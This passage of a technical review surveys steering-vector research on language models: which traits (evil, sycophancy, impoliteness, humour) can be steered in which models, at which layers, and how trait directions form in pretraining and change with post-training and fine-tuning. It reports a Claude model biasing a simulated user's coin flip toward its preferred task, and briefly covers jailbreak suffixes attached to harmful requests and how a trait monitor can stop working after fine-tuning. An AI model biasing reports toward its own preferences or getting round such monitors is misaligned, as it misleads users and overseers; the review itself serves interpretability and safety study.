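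The labels mostly describe what a model does by default. To save computing time, Zeng and colleagues tried to predict each label without steering. They predicted that a trait would be natural if its baseline was at least 70, intractable if the model refused to write examples, and steerable otherwise. The predictions matched the full labels for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. The labels for agentic traits therefore agree mainly because both models give resourceful, cooperative answers without steering, and this agreement is weak evidence that the trait directions have the same effect in both. The test also used written answers to questions such as how to proceed when a teammate agent has stopped work, and the models may act differently in a real task.

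Default traits also stayed stronger when Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at once. They tested all 171 pairs of generic traits in Qwen3-8B, with both vectors at full strength. In 64 pairs, both traits stayed strong. In 67, one stayed strong while the other fell by more than 20 points from its level when steered alone. In the other 40, all of them pairs of steerable traits, both fell by more than 20 points.

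Conflict between the traits can't explain all of these failures, since *angry* and *evil* are compatible and that pair also collapsed. Steering strongly toward two traits at once may have ruined the text. The vectors in the 40 collapsed pairs had a mean cosine of 0.24, higher than in the other pairs, so together they pushed the activations further in a shared direction. The experiment did not include gpt-oss-20b, which has seven steerable generic traits and so only 21 pairs that could fail this way, compared with 120 in Qwen3-8B.

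### Traits that fall, and traits that don't move

A ceiling could explain why steering fails to raise a trait's score, but not why the score drops sharply. Adding the humour vector to gpt-oss-20b lowered its humour score by an average of 27.4 points, yet Zeng and colleagues list humour among the model's most natural traits. Their rule for this label sets no lower limit on the gain, so it treats a trait whose score falls under steering the same as one whose score doesn't change.

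The strongest steering may have damaged the text so much that the jokes stopped working, or the vector may have had the wrong sign at some layers. Steering often has the reverse effect on individual prompts, but the average effect was still positive in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, so an average drop of 27 points needs further explanation. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found the same steering failures in two models that differed in size, architecture and training, though only on multiple-choice questions.

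The four intractable generic traits in gpt-oss-20b started low and hardly rose. Averaging over layers could produce this result by itself. If a vector raised a trait by 40 points at one layer and by 2 points at each of four others, the mean gain would be 9.6 and the trait would count as intractable, even though a developer could steer it well at the right layer.

A failed extraction is also weak evidence that a direction is missing. The standard method could not find one direction in the safety-trained gpt-oss-20b, but Zeng and colleagues recovered it from a fine-tuned relative of that model.

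### Other explanations for the gap

Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b differ in family, size and post-training, so the survey can't show which of these differences causes the gap. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and call the contrast exploratory.

The judge is a further problem, because gpt-oss-20b graded its own answers as well as Qwen's. Its scores resembled GPT-4.1-mini's on answers from a third model, but that comparison can't show whether gpt-oss-20b scores its own style too highly. If it tends to rate its ordinary answers as more charismatic or optimistic than another judge would, its baselines rise and steerable traits get classified as natural. The generic results are consistent with this bias.

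The survey also has no random or shuffled-label vectors as controls. A judge might see some of the most steerable traits, such as hyperbole and impoliteness, in any text that strong steering had made strange. Adding 2.5 times a raw vector may also move the activations much further, relative to their usual length, in one model than in the other.

Chance variation is a smaller concern. In the runs with complete records, each score averaged about 200 answers with a typical standard deviation of 15, so the standard error is about 1 point, or somewhat more because many answers share a question. Optimism's gain is only 0.3 points above the cutoff, so it could easily have cleared it by chance. The 10-point difference between the models' mean generic gains is too large for sampling error to explain.

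The labels are less certain, because moving the cutoff for the gain to 5 or 15 changed up to 10 of them per model, though Qwen3-8B still had more steerable generic traits. Zeng and colleagues report that moving the baseline cutoff from 70 to 65 or 75 changed none. This is puzzling, because five Qwen traits have baselines within 5 points of 70, and under their rule, a trait's label would change whenever the cutoff passed its baseline.

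### Equal pushes in three families

Scherbakov and colleagues measured steering strength as a fraction of each model's typical activation length, which made it more comparable across models. They steered Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gemma-2-9b-it towards both sides of 1,035 contrasts, and combined the judge's ratings of expression, relevance and fluency into one score from 0 to 2. At each model's best layer and strength, the average score was 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma. The families are therefore about equally steerable on average, but they could still differ greatly on particular traits.

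Steering pushes of the same size relative to each model's activations caused much more repetition in some models than in others. Scherbakov and colleagues pushed by half the typical activation length at each model's best layer and flagged an answer as repetitive if more than 30% of its three-word sequences recurred. When they pushed towards the second side of each contrast, such as coldness in *warmth versus coldness*, they flagged 47.0% of answers in Qwen, 19.1% in Llama and 1.9% in Gemma. When they pushed towards the first side, they flagged 16.6%, 5.5% and 0.6% respectively.

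Random pushes also have different effects in different models. In another experiment, Scherbakov and colleagues attached optimised strings of nonsense to harmful requests, which made the models more likely to comply. They then pushed the models along five safety-related directions, chosen separately for each model. The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers to AdvBench requests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

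| Model | No steering | Safety directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

Random directions produced about a third of the reduction in Qwen but hardly any in Llama. Without this control, the safety directions would look more than three times as effective in Qwen as in Llama. Subtracting the random effect lowers the ratio to 2.3. Gemma gave so few harmful answers to begin with that steering had little room to reduce them, so it's unclear from this experiment whether its safety directions work.

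Even the ranking of models can depend on how the researcher chooses the vector. In *Steer Like the LLM*, what appears to be the difference in means worked much better in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct than in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The order reversed with the best of the other methods that seem to add a constant vector, with which Qwen scored only 71.6. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also overtook Qwen, rising from 46.1 to 79.3.

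Other steering methods show this sensitivity too. *Steering off Course* (2025) examined three and found all of them "extremely brittle across models and tasks". It recommends testing any steering method on a wide range of models, because even slightly different models may show a behaviour in very different ways.

### Where in the network steering works best

Zeng and colleagues found that steering most often worked best at layer 20 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 of 24 in gpt-oss-20b, or 56% and 63% of the way through. These relative depths are closer than the layer numbers, but the main search tried only every fifth layer, so the best layer in either model could be a few layers away.

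Scherbakov and colleagues tried every layer in the middle third of their three models. The table shows where the judge found the concepts most strongly expressed and the range of layers that reached at least 90% of that maximum.

| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | Layers within 90% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 19 of 36 | 0.53 | 16–24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 of 32 | 0.44 | 13–18 |
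| gemma-2-9b | 22 of 42 | 0.52 | 20–27 |

The relative depths are similar across the three models, but testing only the middle third of the layers guaranteed some similarity. Three layers picked at random from the tested ranges would be at least this close together about one time in five. The ranges of layers that work well are better evidence of similarity. Llama's range ends at layer 18 and Gemma's begins at layer 20, so no single layer number works well in all three models, but any relative depth between 48% and 56% does.

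The rule that steering works best halfway through a model fails in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. *Steering at the Source* located the main effect for most traits at layer 20 (71% of the way through), compared with layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (44%). Comparing relative depths instead of layer numbers widens the gap between the two models. The halfway point in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is layer 14, and Feng and colleagues found that even layer 15 was much worse than layer 20.

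The best layer is more consistent within a model. Two research groups found layer 14 best in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two found layer 20 best in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and two found layers 19 and 20 best in Qwen3-8B, although they used different traits and texts. A developer can reasonably reuse a published layer for the same model, but should search again for a different one.

Scherbakov and colleagues propose a way to shorten that search. They measured how much each feed-forward block adds along a concept's final direction, the one it has after the last layer. In the early middle layers, the blocks write *against* this direction. They begin to write along it at block 19 in Qwen, 15 in Llama and 23 in Gemma, each within one of the best steering layer. If a researcher pushes too early, the next blocks undo part of the push. If the researcher pushes too late, fewer blocks remain to amplify it.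 The predicted effect of a push at layer r is

E(r) = Σ max(m_b, 0) × Π (1 + g_j)

The sum runs over blocks b from r onwards, and the product runs over blocks j from r to b − 1. Here m_b is the amount that block b adds along the final direction, and g_j is block j's addition as a fraction of what earlier blocks have accumulated.

Suppose three blocks have m = −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and the first two have g = −0.5 and 0.5. Pushing before the first block gives 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.20. Pushing before the second gives 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.40, and pushing before the third gives 0.20. The best place to push is just after the first block, which works against the direction.

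The calculation uses only activations from the extraction stories, without steering. It predicted that the best layers for the three models would be 19, 15 and 23, each within one layer of the one with the best judge scores. Three models of similar size are a small test, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would be a good fourth because its best layer comes much later.

### Attention heads in Qwen and Llama

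*Steering at the Source* (by Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues) narrowed the search from layers to attention heads. The researchers extracted a trait vector from the output of each attention block and measured each head's contribution as the dot product of its part with the full vector. They tested six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and chronic helplessness.

In both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three heads in a single layer had a large effect on several different traits. These were heads 3, 5 and 28 of layer 20 in Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 of layer 14 in Llama. Hallucination was an exception in Qwen, where the researchers steered it with heads 8, 9 and 11 of layer 19 instead. The difference in head numbers between the two models is not meaningful, because reordering a layer's heads together with their weights does not change the model.

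These heads also seem to affect trait expression without steering. The researchers prompted the models to show a trait, then zeroed the output of the high-scoring heads in three layers. Trait scores fell sharply in both models. In Qwen, zeroing random heads had no such effect, and zeroing the high-scoring ones left coherence and MMLU accuracy stable.

However, the heads were not equally useful for every trait. For hallucination, the researchers found the highest trait score they could reach while keeping coherence at or above a threshold, and averaged it across thresholds starting at 80. Steering the selected heads scored 69.0 in Qwen but 38.5 in Llama, where steering the full residual stream just after the attention block scored 56.3. The best place to steer a trait can therefore differ between models even when both have heads associated with it.

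In two larger models, the effective layers were more spread out. Steering the attention output worked at six layers between 18 and 28 in gemma-3-12b-it, and at layers 27, 32 and 39 in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, where the best layer depended on the trait. *Steering at the Source* suggests that larger models distribute the function more widely, but these two models also differ from the smaller ones in design. The Gemma model uses a different arrangement of normalisation and attention, and the larger Qwen sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. In such models, a layer chosen by testing one trait may work poorly for another.

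## When in training do trait directions form, and do they survive post-training?

In OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers published copies saved throughout training, directions for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness could steer the model after about 0.2% of pretraining. Directions from the end of pretraining still steer the finished assistant, though less strongly than the assistant's own directions. Except for sycophancy, directions from the very beginning hardly steer it. Most of the detailed evidence comes from two open-weight models, OLMo with 7 billion parameters and another with 8 billion.

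### Selecting a character or building one

To predict text, a base model has to anticipate what all kinds of people would write or do, from politicians to characters in novels. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining therefore teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit the general idea to earlier writers.

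In the formal version of *The Persona Selection Model*, the base model has implicit probabilities for what sort of character the Assistant is. Each training example raises the probability of characters who would have answered that way. Suppose the Assistant is equally likely to be polite or rude, and that a polite character would give a certain training answer with probability 0.8 and a rude one with probability 0.2. After one such example, the probability that the Assistant is polite is

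(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

After a second it is 0.94. The model's concept of politeness hasn't changed, only its estimate of who the Assistant is.

Post-training could instead build new trait representations. Marks and colleagues accept that this is possible, since networks with random starting weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone. They think chatbots are more likely to reuse existing representations, because adapting a character the model has already learned is an easy way to fit the training data.

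The two hypotheses make different predictions about a politeness direction extracted from a base model. If post-training selects, this direction should have a cosine near 1 with the one extracted from the assistant, and it should still steer the assistant. The assistant's ordinary replies would lie further towards the polite end. If post-training builds, the base direction should have little effect on the assistant, and extracting the direction again from the assistant should give a different vector. Post-training could also preserve the direction but make the later layers respond to it less, in which case the cosine would stay high but steering would weaken.

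The selection hypothesis is hard to refute with a single trait, because Marks and colleagues allow that post-training teaches some new things, such as tool-use syntax, and leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour their model explains. Finding one new trait direction would therefore not contradict the hypothesis, though finding that most of the base model's directions had stopped working in the assistant would.

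Marks and colleagues cite evidence that a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into features) trained on a base model usually works well on the post-trained version too. In one study they cite, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. But such features often concern refusal, responses to false information or questions about the model's own emotions, so they could matter a good deal for personality. Marks and colleagues also warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would overestimate how common reused features are.

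They also cite a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues, which found features in a Claude model that were active on text where people were sycophantic or sarcastic. Strengthening these features made the Assistant behave the same way. This shows that one model uses the same features for the Assistant and for other people, but not that the features existed before post-training. Testing that requires a comparison with earlier checkpoints.

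### Extracting a trait from a base model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) in 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The checkpoints range from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens, and most are from early in the run.

The usual extraction method depends on system prompts, which a base model hasn't learned to follow. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore described a character, Alex, who wants to cause harm in one version and to help people in the other. The model then continued a sentence that began, for example, "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". They filtered the continuations with a judge model, as usual, and took the difference in mean activations between the two versions as the vector.

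They first steered each checkpoint with its own vector. They scaled the vector to half the typical activation length at layer 16 for three of the traits, and to 30% of the typical length at layer 20 for humour. Scaling mattered because activation lengths change a great deal in early training.

### When each trait becomes steerable

The table shows how many points steering added to the judge's trait score at six of the checkpoints; "ns" marks changes that were not statistically significant.

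| Tokens seen | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion | 9.7 | 12.1 | 16.9 | no vector |
| 21 billion | 8.7 (ns) | 8.8 (ns) | 13.6 | 1.2 (ns) |
| 84 billion | 18.6 | 7.6 (ns) | 25.6 | 5.3 |
| 415 billion | 15.6 | 42.5 | 27.1 | 4.7 |
| 3.0 trillion | 17.6 | 13.6 | 25.4 | 8.2 |
| 6.1 trillion | 16.5 | 16.2 | 38.1 | 5.3 |

At 4.2 billion tokens, the model could not write coherent text about Alex. At 8.4 billion, some of the text was coherent, but it didn't show the trait. Three of the four traits had usable vectors at the next checkpoint, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues report as 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may have formed earlier, because this method can't detect a trait until the model can write about it.

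The early effects are crude but recognisable. At 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model wrote that Alex would deal with business competitors by producing things nobody else could, while the model with the evil vector added wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them. When asked about the history of the internet, the model steered towards humour wrote about a well-known troll named "Squid", and the judge scored this answer at only 38.5 for humour.

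The impoliteness vectors were the most reliable, with a significant effect at all 15 checkpoints from 12.6 billion tokens onwards. The evil vectors had a significant effect at 14 of the 15. According to Moskvoretskii and colleagues, evil reached its full strength by about 12 billion tokens, but its effect roughly doubled by 29 billion and then varied between 10 and 20 points. The effect for sycophancy varied much more, from about 7 points to 42. With only 20 test prompts, some of this variation is probably chance, so the exact pattern of change over training should be given little weight.

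Humour took longest and never rose by more than 9 points during pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil is simple and common online, while humour requires skills that the base model is still acquiring. This is plausible, but humour was also steered less strongly and at a different layer, which may partly explain its weak effect.

The controls make it unlikely that adding just any large vector would have had the same effect. At five checkpoints, random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had effects near zero, while the trait vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times larger. For sycophancy, the control vectors usually lowered the score.

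### Early vectors in the finished assistant

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether vectors from the pretraining checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant by adding them to OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which answered in its normal chat format. They adjusted the layer and strength for each trait, then used the same settings for vectors from every checkpoint.

| Vector extracted after | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
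|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion tokens | 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.8 (ns) | no vector |
| 84 billion | 3.4 | 4.1 | 0.1 (ns) | 0.0 (ns) |
| 415 billion | 2.1 | 7.2 | 1.2 (ns) | 0.2 (ns) |
| 3.0 trillion | 4.8 | 11.1 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| 6.1 trillion | 11.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 1.2 |

The abstract states that vectors from within the first 0.22% of pretraining "remain effective for steering the fully post-trained instruct models". The table supports this for sycophancy, where the earliest vector had about two-thirds of the effect of the last one. For evil, the earliest vector added 0.09 points on a scale of 100. This effect is statistically significant, presumably because the unsteered assistant scores almost zero on every prompt, but it is too small for a user to notice. The impolite vectors had no significant effect until 3 trillion tokens, about halfway through pretraining, and no humour vector added as much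 as 2 points.

Vectors from the end of pretraining work better than earlier ones. Those from the last base checkpoint clearly make the assistant more evil, sycophantic and impolite, which is hard to explain if post-training builds its trait representations from scratch. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training inherits these directions and mostly adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. The results support this conclusion much better for directions from late pretraining than for the earliest ones.

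### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning

Steering the public OLMo models from each stage of post-training shows at which stage a base vector's effect weakens. In the next table, the first three rows use the vector from the end of pretraining, and the other three use vectors extracted from each post-trained model itself.

| Vector and model | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
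|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base vector, after SFT | 24.0 | 9.8 | 20.0 | 6.4 |
| Base vector, after DPO | 12.6 | 7.7 | 10.3 | 3.2 |
| Base vector, after RLVR | 11.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| Own vector, after SFT | 32.3 | 41.5 | 2.5 (ns) | 23.3 |
| Own vector, after DPO | 17.2 | 26.1 | 17.8 | 11.0 |
| Own vector, after RLVR | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 8.6 |

DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected answers, changed the base vector's effects the most. It roughly halved the effects on evil, impoliteness and humour, and reduced the effect on sycophancy by about a fifth. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changed most of the effects only slightly, perhaps because the reward depends on whether an answer is correct rather than on its tone.

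DPO also removed most of the early vectors' remaining effect. The evil vector from 29 billion tokens into pretraining added 11.9 points after SFT, 2.9 after DPO and 1.4 in the finished assistant. Vectors from very early in pretraining can therefore steer an instruction-following model, so coming from so early does not fully explain their weak effect in the finished assistant.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also conclude that SFT suppresses impoliteness, because the SFT model's own impolite vector had almost no effect. They suggest that the polite example answers used in SFT caused this. But the *base* vector raised impoliteness in the same model by 20 points, so the model could still produce rude text. The two tests used different layers and strengths, and the SFT model may have produced too little rude text to extract a good vector. The weak effect of its own vector is probably better evidence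 about the quality of the extraction than about the effect of SFT.

A smaller steering effect has several possible explanations. The assistant's ordinary activations may have moved further from evil, so the same amount of steering no longer shifts them far enough. The later layers may have become less sensitive to the direction, or the steered model may refuse more often. The selection hypothesis predicts the shift in ordinary activations, which researchers could test by projecting activations from unsteered replies to the same questions onto a fixed trait direction before and after DPO.

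The finished assistant's own vectors had 1.7 to 7.5 times the effect of the last base vector. Post-training may add something to each trait's representation, but the gap could also come from the format of the text used to extract the vectors. The base vectors came from stories about Alex, while the assistant's own vectors presumably came from answers in a chat. In OLMo, such differences in format alone can turn a vector by more than 60 degrees.

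### What a cosine of 0.3 means

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees) with the vector for the same trait at the end of pretraining, though this is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. The similarity then rose steadily. The vectors changed little between neighbouring checkpoints throughout, and the largest changes came early.

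An early trait vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.3 to the final direction has a component of 0.3 along that direction and about 0.95 at right angles to it. Steering the final model with the early vector therefore moves its activations mostly at right angles to the final trait direction.

Two such different vectors can both steer the same trait largely because each steers a different model. The early evil vector worked well in the early model, and the final vector worked well in the final model. The vectors don't need to be similar for this to happen, since different directions can have the same effect in different models, as in the toy model and its rotated twin.

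Steering the *later* model with the *early* vector is the more demanding test. If the effect were proportional to the early vector's component along the final direction, the early vector would have 30% of the final vector's effect. In the finished assistant, its effect was about 1% of the final vector's for evil, 8% for impoliteness and 66% for sycophancy. The effect for evil may be so small because a weak push along a trait direction can do almost nothing even when a stronger push has a large effect. The effect for sycophancy may be larger because its vector changed less than the others. On a two-dimensional map of the vectors, only sycophancy stayed close to its starting point, while evil and impoliteness moved in parallel.

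The cosine may also underestimate how stable the traits are, because each vector came from at most 100 continuations per side, and fewer passed the judge at early checkpoints. Suppose that repeating the extraction gave a cosine of 0.5 at the earliest checkpoint and 0.9 at the last. Two identical directions would then have a measured cosine of √(0.5 × 0.9), or 0.67, and a measured 0.3 would correspond to a true cosine of about 0.45. Sampling error of this size would explain part of the difference, but not most of it.

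The text also changed between checkpoints, because each checkpoint wrote its own continuations, and a model trained on 12 billion tokens writes about evil differently from one trained on 6 trillion. The vector would change with the text even if the model's representation of evil stayed the same. A better test would run the same stories through every checkpoint, as Scherbakov and colleagues did across model families.

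Finally, drift in the coordinate system could have lowered the cosine. Fitting a map between two checkpoints on neutral text, as was done between families, could correct for this. If the mapped early vector had a cosine of 0.8 with the final one, the trait would have kept its position relative to the model's other concepts while the axes moved. If the cosine stayed at 0.3, the representation of the trait would have changed.

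### Descriptions, dialogues and stories

Vectors that steer the same trait can also have low cosines at a single checkpoint, where neither drift nor further training can be the cause. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil vectors from the final base model in three ways. The first used the usual description of Alex. The second gave the model short conversations in which Alex replies cruelly, then had it write Alex's next reply. The third gave it example stories about malicious people, then had it continue a neutral scenario. The researchers drafted these stories with a Llama model whose safety training had been removed, because leading commercial models often refuse to write them.

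Every pair of these vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.5, yet steering with any one of them made the model's text more evil in all three formats. The table's rows show the source of each vector, and its columns show the kind of text the steered model wrote.

| Vector from | Description | Dialogue | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 (ns) |
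| Story | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |
| All three combined | 9.0 | 20.1 | 8.3 |

The kind of text being steered mattered more than the source of the vector. Each vector made dialogues much more evil than stories, and the story vector steered dialogues better than the dialogue vector did.

Some of the difference in direction is probably sampling error. Only 14% of dialogue pairs and 28% of story pairs passed the judge, compared with 72% of description pairs, so the dialogue vector was computed from very little text. Even so, if vectors for evil from two kinds of text at the same checkpoint have a cosine below 0.5, a cosine of 0.3 across almost all of pretraining is a less dramatic change than it would be if the baseline were 1.

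The ranking of the three methods is uncertain. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the description vector had the largest average effect and the dialogue vector the smallest. When the researchers repeated the extraction and scoring with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the dialogue vector had the largest. The choice of judge hardly affected the vectors themselves. For all four traits, vectors from text selected by one judge had cosines of at least 0.93 with those from text selected by the other.

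### Changing kinds of evil and sycophancy

A trait such as evil can take different forms, and the mixture may change during training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a language model label the continuations from which they had extracted the evil vectors, using the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a wounded ego, harm in the name of an ideal, and sadism, or harm for pleasure.

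The broad profile was stable. Wounded ego and idealism were rare at every checkpoint, which may partly reflect the situations in the prompts. But sadism became more common early in pretraining, when the evil vector was changing fastest.

The sycophancy labels covered three forms: validating someone's emotions, accepting a doubtful premise, and being indirect about a problem. Emotional validation was rare throughout, and indirectness declined steadily during pretraining. Since emotional validation is probably the form that overlaps most with warmth, these sycophancy vectors may be less related to warmth than vectors from a chatbot's supportive replies would be.

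These results help explain why the vectors changed. If early "evil" text contains less sadism than later text, the difference in means will include less of whatever represents sadism. But both the text and the vectors changed fastest early on, so the timing alone can't establish that one caused the other. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because people identified only 28 instances across the four roots of evil in the human check, including two of wounded ego.

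The source of the vector also affects the kind of evil that steering produces. In OLMo, harm as a means to an end was the most common form with every vector, but description vectors brought out more wounded ego, while dialogue vectors brought out more idealism and very little sadism. Two vectors can therefore raise the evil score equally while making the model evil in different ways.

### The replication in Apertus-8B

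Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study with Apertus-8B, a multilingual model trained on different data with a different recipe. They used 15 checkpoints between 210 billion and 15 trillion tokens. The first checkpoint is 1.4% of the way through pretraining, at about 17 times the token count at which OLMo's first vectors appeared. The replication therefore can't test whether traits form as early in Apertus as in OLMo.

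At the first checkpoint, the evil and impolite vectors had steering effects of 10.9 and 22.9 points. The sycophantic vector added 8.5 points, which was not quite significant. Its first clear effect came at 630 billion tokens. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also report that Apertus was easier to steer towards humour than OLMo was, but their detailed tables for Apertus cover only the other three traits.

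The published results for Apertus cover early vectors in both the final base model and the assistant, which makes it possible to separate the effects of further pretraining from those of post-training. For each trait, the base-model tests use the same prompts, layer and strength throughout.

| Vector extracted after | Target | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 billion tokens | Final base model | 2.8 (ns) | 16.1 | 11.1 |
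| 2.9 trillion | Final base model | 10.2 | 16.2 | 17.2 |
| 15 trillion | Final base model | 14.0 | 26.3 | 24.2 |
| 210 billion tokens | Assistant | 2.6 | 3.5 (ns) | 9.4 |
| 2.9 trillion | Assistant | 0.0 (ns) | 16.8 | 29.4 |
| 15 trillion | Assistant | 4.5 | 29.8 | 28.7 |

In the final base model, the first sycophantic vector had 61% of the effect of the last one, and the first impolite vector had 46%. In the post-trained assistant, these shares fell to 12% and 33%. Early directions for these two traits thus remained fairly effective through almost all of pretraining, then weakened further relative to the last ones in post-training.

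Impoliteness vectors began to steer the assistant strongly when extracted from checkpoints at about 3 trillion tokens in both Apertus and OLMo. The match may be a coincidence, because that point is a fifth of the way through pretraining in one model and halfway through in the other, and the checkpoints are far apart.

Evil is the main exception. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens are almost ineffective in the assistant, but evil vectors from *any* checkpoint seem weak there. The last one added only 4.5 points, and the best result, 9.2 points, came from a vector extracted at 420 billion tokens. The researchers applied early vectors at twice the strength of later ones (0.6 versus 0.3), so the results can't show whether early evil vectors are worse than late ones in this assistant.

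For sycophancy and impoliteness, by contrast, the last base vectors had three to four times as much effect in the Apertus assistant as in OLMo's. The Apertus assistant also had preference training, so this training doesn't always weaken base directions as much as DPO did in OLMo. The content of the preference data probably matters more than the method.

The other findings partly replicated in Apertus. Vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories again had cosines below 0.5 with one another, but this time each kind of text responded most to the vector extracted from that kind. Sadism again became more common during pretraining, but the decline in indirect sycophancy did not recur. The trait vectors moved less than in OLMo, which is unsurprising because the first checkpoint was so late.

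### Other comparisons of base models and assistants

The most direct test of the two hypotheses would run the same text through a base model and its assistant, extract a vector from each, and compute the cosine similarity between them. Scherbakov and colleagues could make this comparison, because they extracted concept vectors from both versions of three models. In their main experiments, however, they ran the base models on web pages and the instruction-tuned models on chats. In each family, the vectors found at least one verified example of each of the 1,036 concepts in one of the two collections. This result shows how well the vectors detect concepts, but not how similar the directions are in the two versions.

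Their comparison of prompt formats in Qwen3-8B comes closer. The mean cosine between the plain-text and assistant-format vectors was 0.962. The plain-text vectors seem to have come from the base model and the assistant-format vectors from the instruction-tuned one. If so, post-training and the change of format together turned the typical vector by only about 16 degrees. This strongly supports the selection hypothesis, at least for how a model represents stories it reads. *The Assistant Axis* likewise found high cosines between the main role components of Gemma 2 27B and its base model when both processed the same answers.

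The Qwen comparison covers only post-training and keeps the text fixed, while the OLMo comparison, which gave 0.3, covers nearly all of pretraining and uses new text at each checkpoint. The two results suggest that trait directions change much more during pretraining than after it, although we can't tell from these numbers alone how much of the gap comes from the text.

Researchers outside the developer can't make this comparison for larger commercial models. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in neutral text. They expect emotional behaviour to draw on what the model learned about people in pretraining, but suggest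 that post-training may have adapted it to guide the Assistant.

These vectors describe the post-trained model that wrote the stories. Projecting the base model's activations onto them could show whether post-training made calm or desperation more active, but checking whether the direction for calm had moved would require extracting the vector again from the base model. This distinction matters for the two hypotheses because selection predicts that activity changes while the direction changes little.

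Marks and colleagues compared the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with that of its base model. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks for the model, one it likes and one it strongly dislikes. The model had to continue the *user's* message with the result of the flip. In one example, where heads meant a probability problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the post-trained model favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while the base model usually gave each result about 50%.

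If post-training only selected a character for the Assistant, the Assistant's preferences should not affect the model's predictions of how a user's coin lands. Marks and colleagues regard such an effect as evidence against the extreme view that a post-trained model still merely predicts text. One of their explanations is that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, even other characters' words. Another is that the model itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. The first explanation would require no new trait directions, only a shift along existing ones in more contexts than the developers intended.

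## Does fine-tuning move a model along its trait directions, or change the directions?

Fine-tuning mostly moves a model along its existing trait directions, as far as anyone has checked. The evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o and open-weight models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Training on harmful text shifts a model's activations along existing directions, and pushing the activations back reduces the harmful behaviour. But most of these experiments use the original directions throughout, so they can't show whether the directions changed too. Few researchers have extracted the directions again after fine-tuning. In the broadest comparison, reinforcement learning largely preserved them, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them.

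### Measuring a shift and a rotation

Let h̄₀ be a model's mean activation on a set of texts before fine-tuning, and h̄₁ its mean activation on the same texts afterwards. If v₀ is the trait direction from the original model, the model's shift along it is

shift = (h̄₁ − h̄₀) · v₀ / ‖v₀‖

To find out whether the direction itself has turned, one has to repeat the extraction in the fine-tuned model, which gives a new vector v₁, and compute its cosine similarity with the old one:

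cos θ = cos(v₀, v₁)

The formula for the shift doesn't contain v₁, so it can't detect a rotation. In the toy model, the warm mean is (3, 1), the cold mean is (1, 1) and v₀ is (2, 0). Suppose ordinary replies average (2, 1). If fine-tuning adds (1, 0) to every activation, the shift is 1 and the direction stays the same. If fine-tuning instead moves the warm mean to (2, 2) and the cold mean to (2, 0) but leaves ordinary replies unchanged, the shift is 0, even though the new direction, v₁ = (0, 2), is at right angles to v₀. A monitor that still used v₀ would then give warm and cold replies the same average reading.

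Projecting labelled warm and cold texts onto the old vector can at least show that something is wrong. The gap between the two groups along v₀ is ‖v₁‖ cos θ, which falls if the direction turns or if v₁ gets shorter because the model separates warm from cold text less strongly. If the gap halves, the direction may have rotated by 60 degrees or the vector may be half as long, and only a new extraction can distinguish the two.

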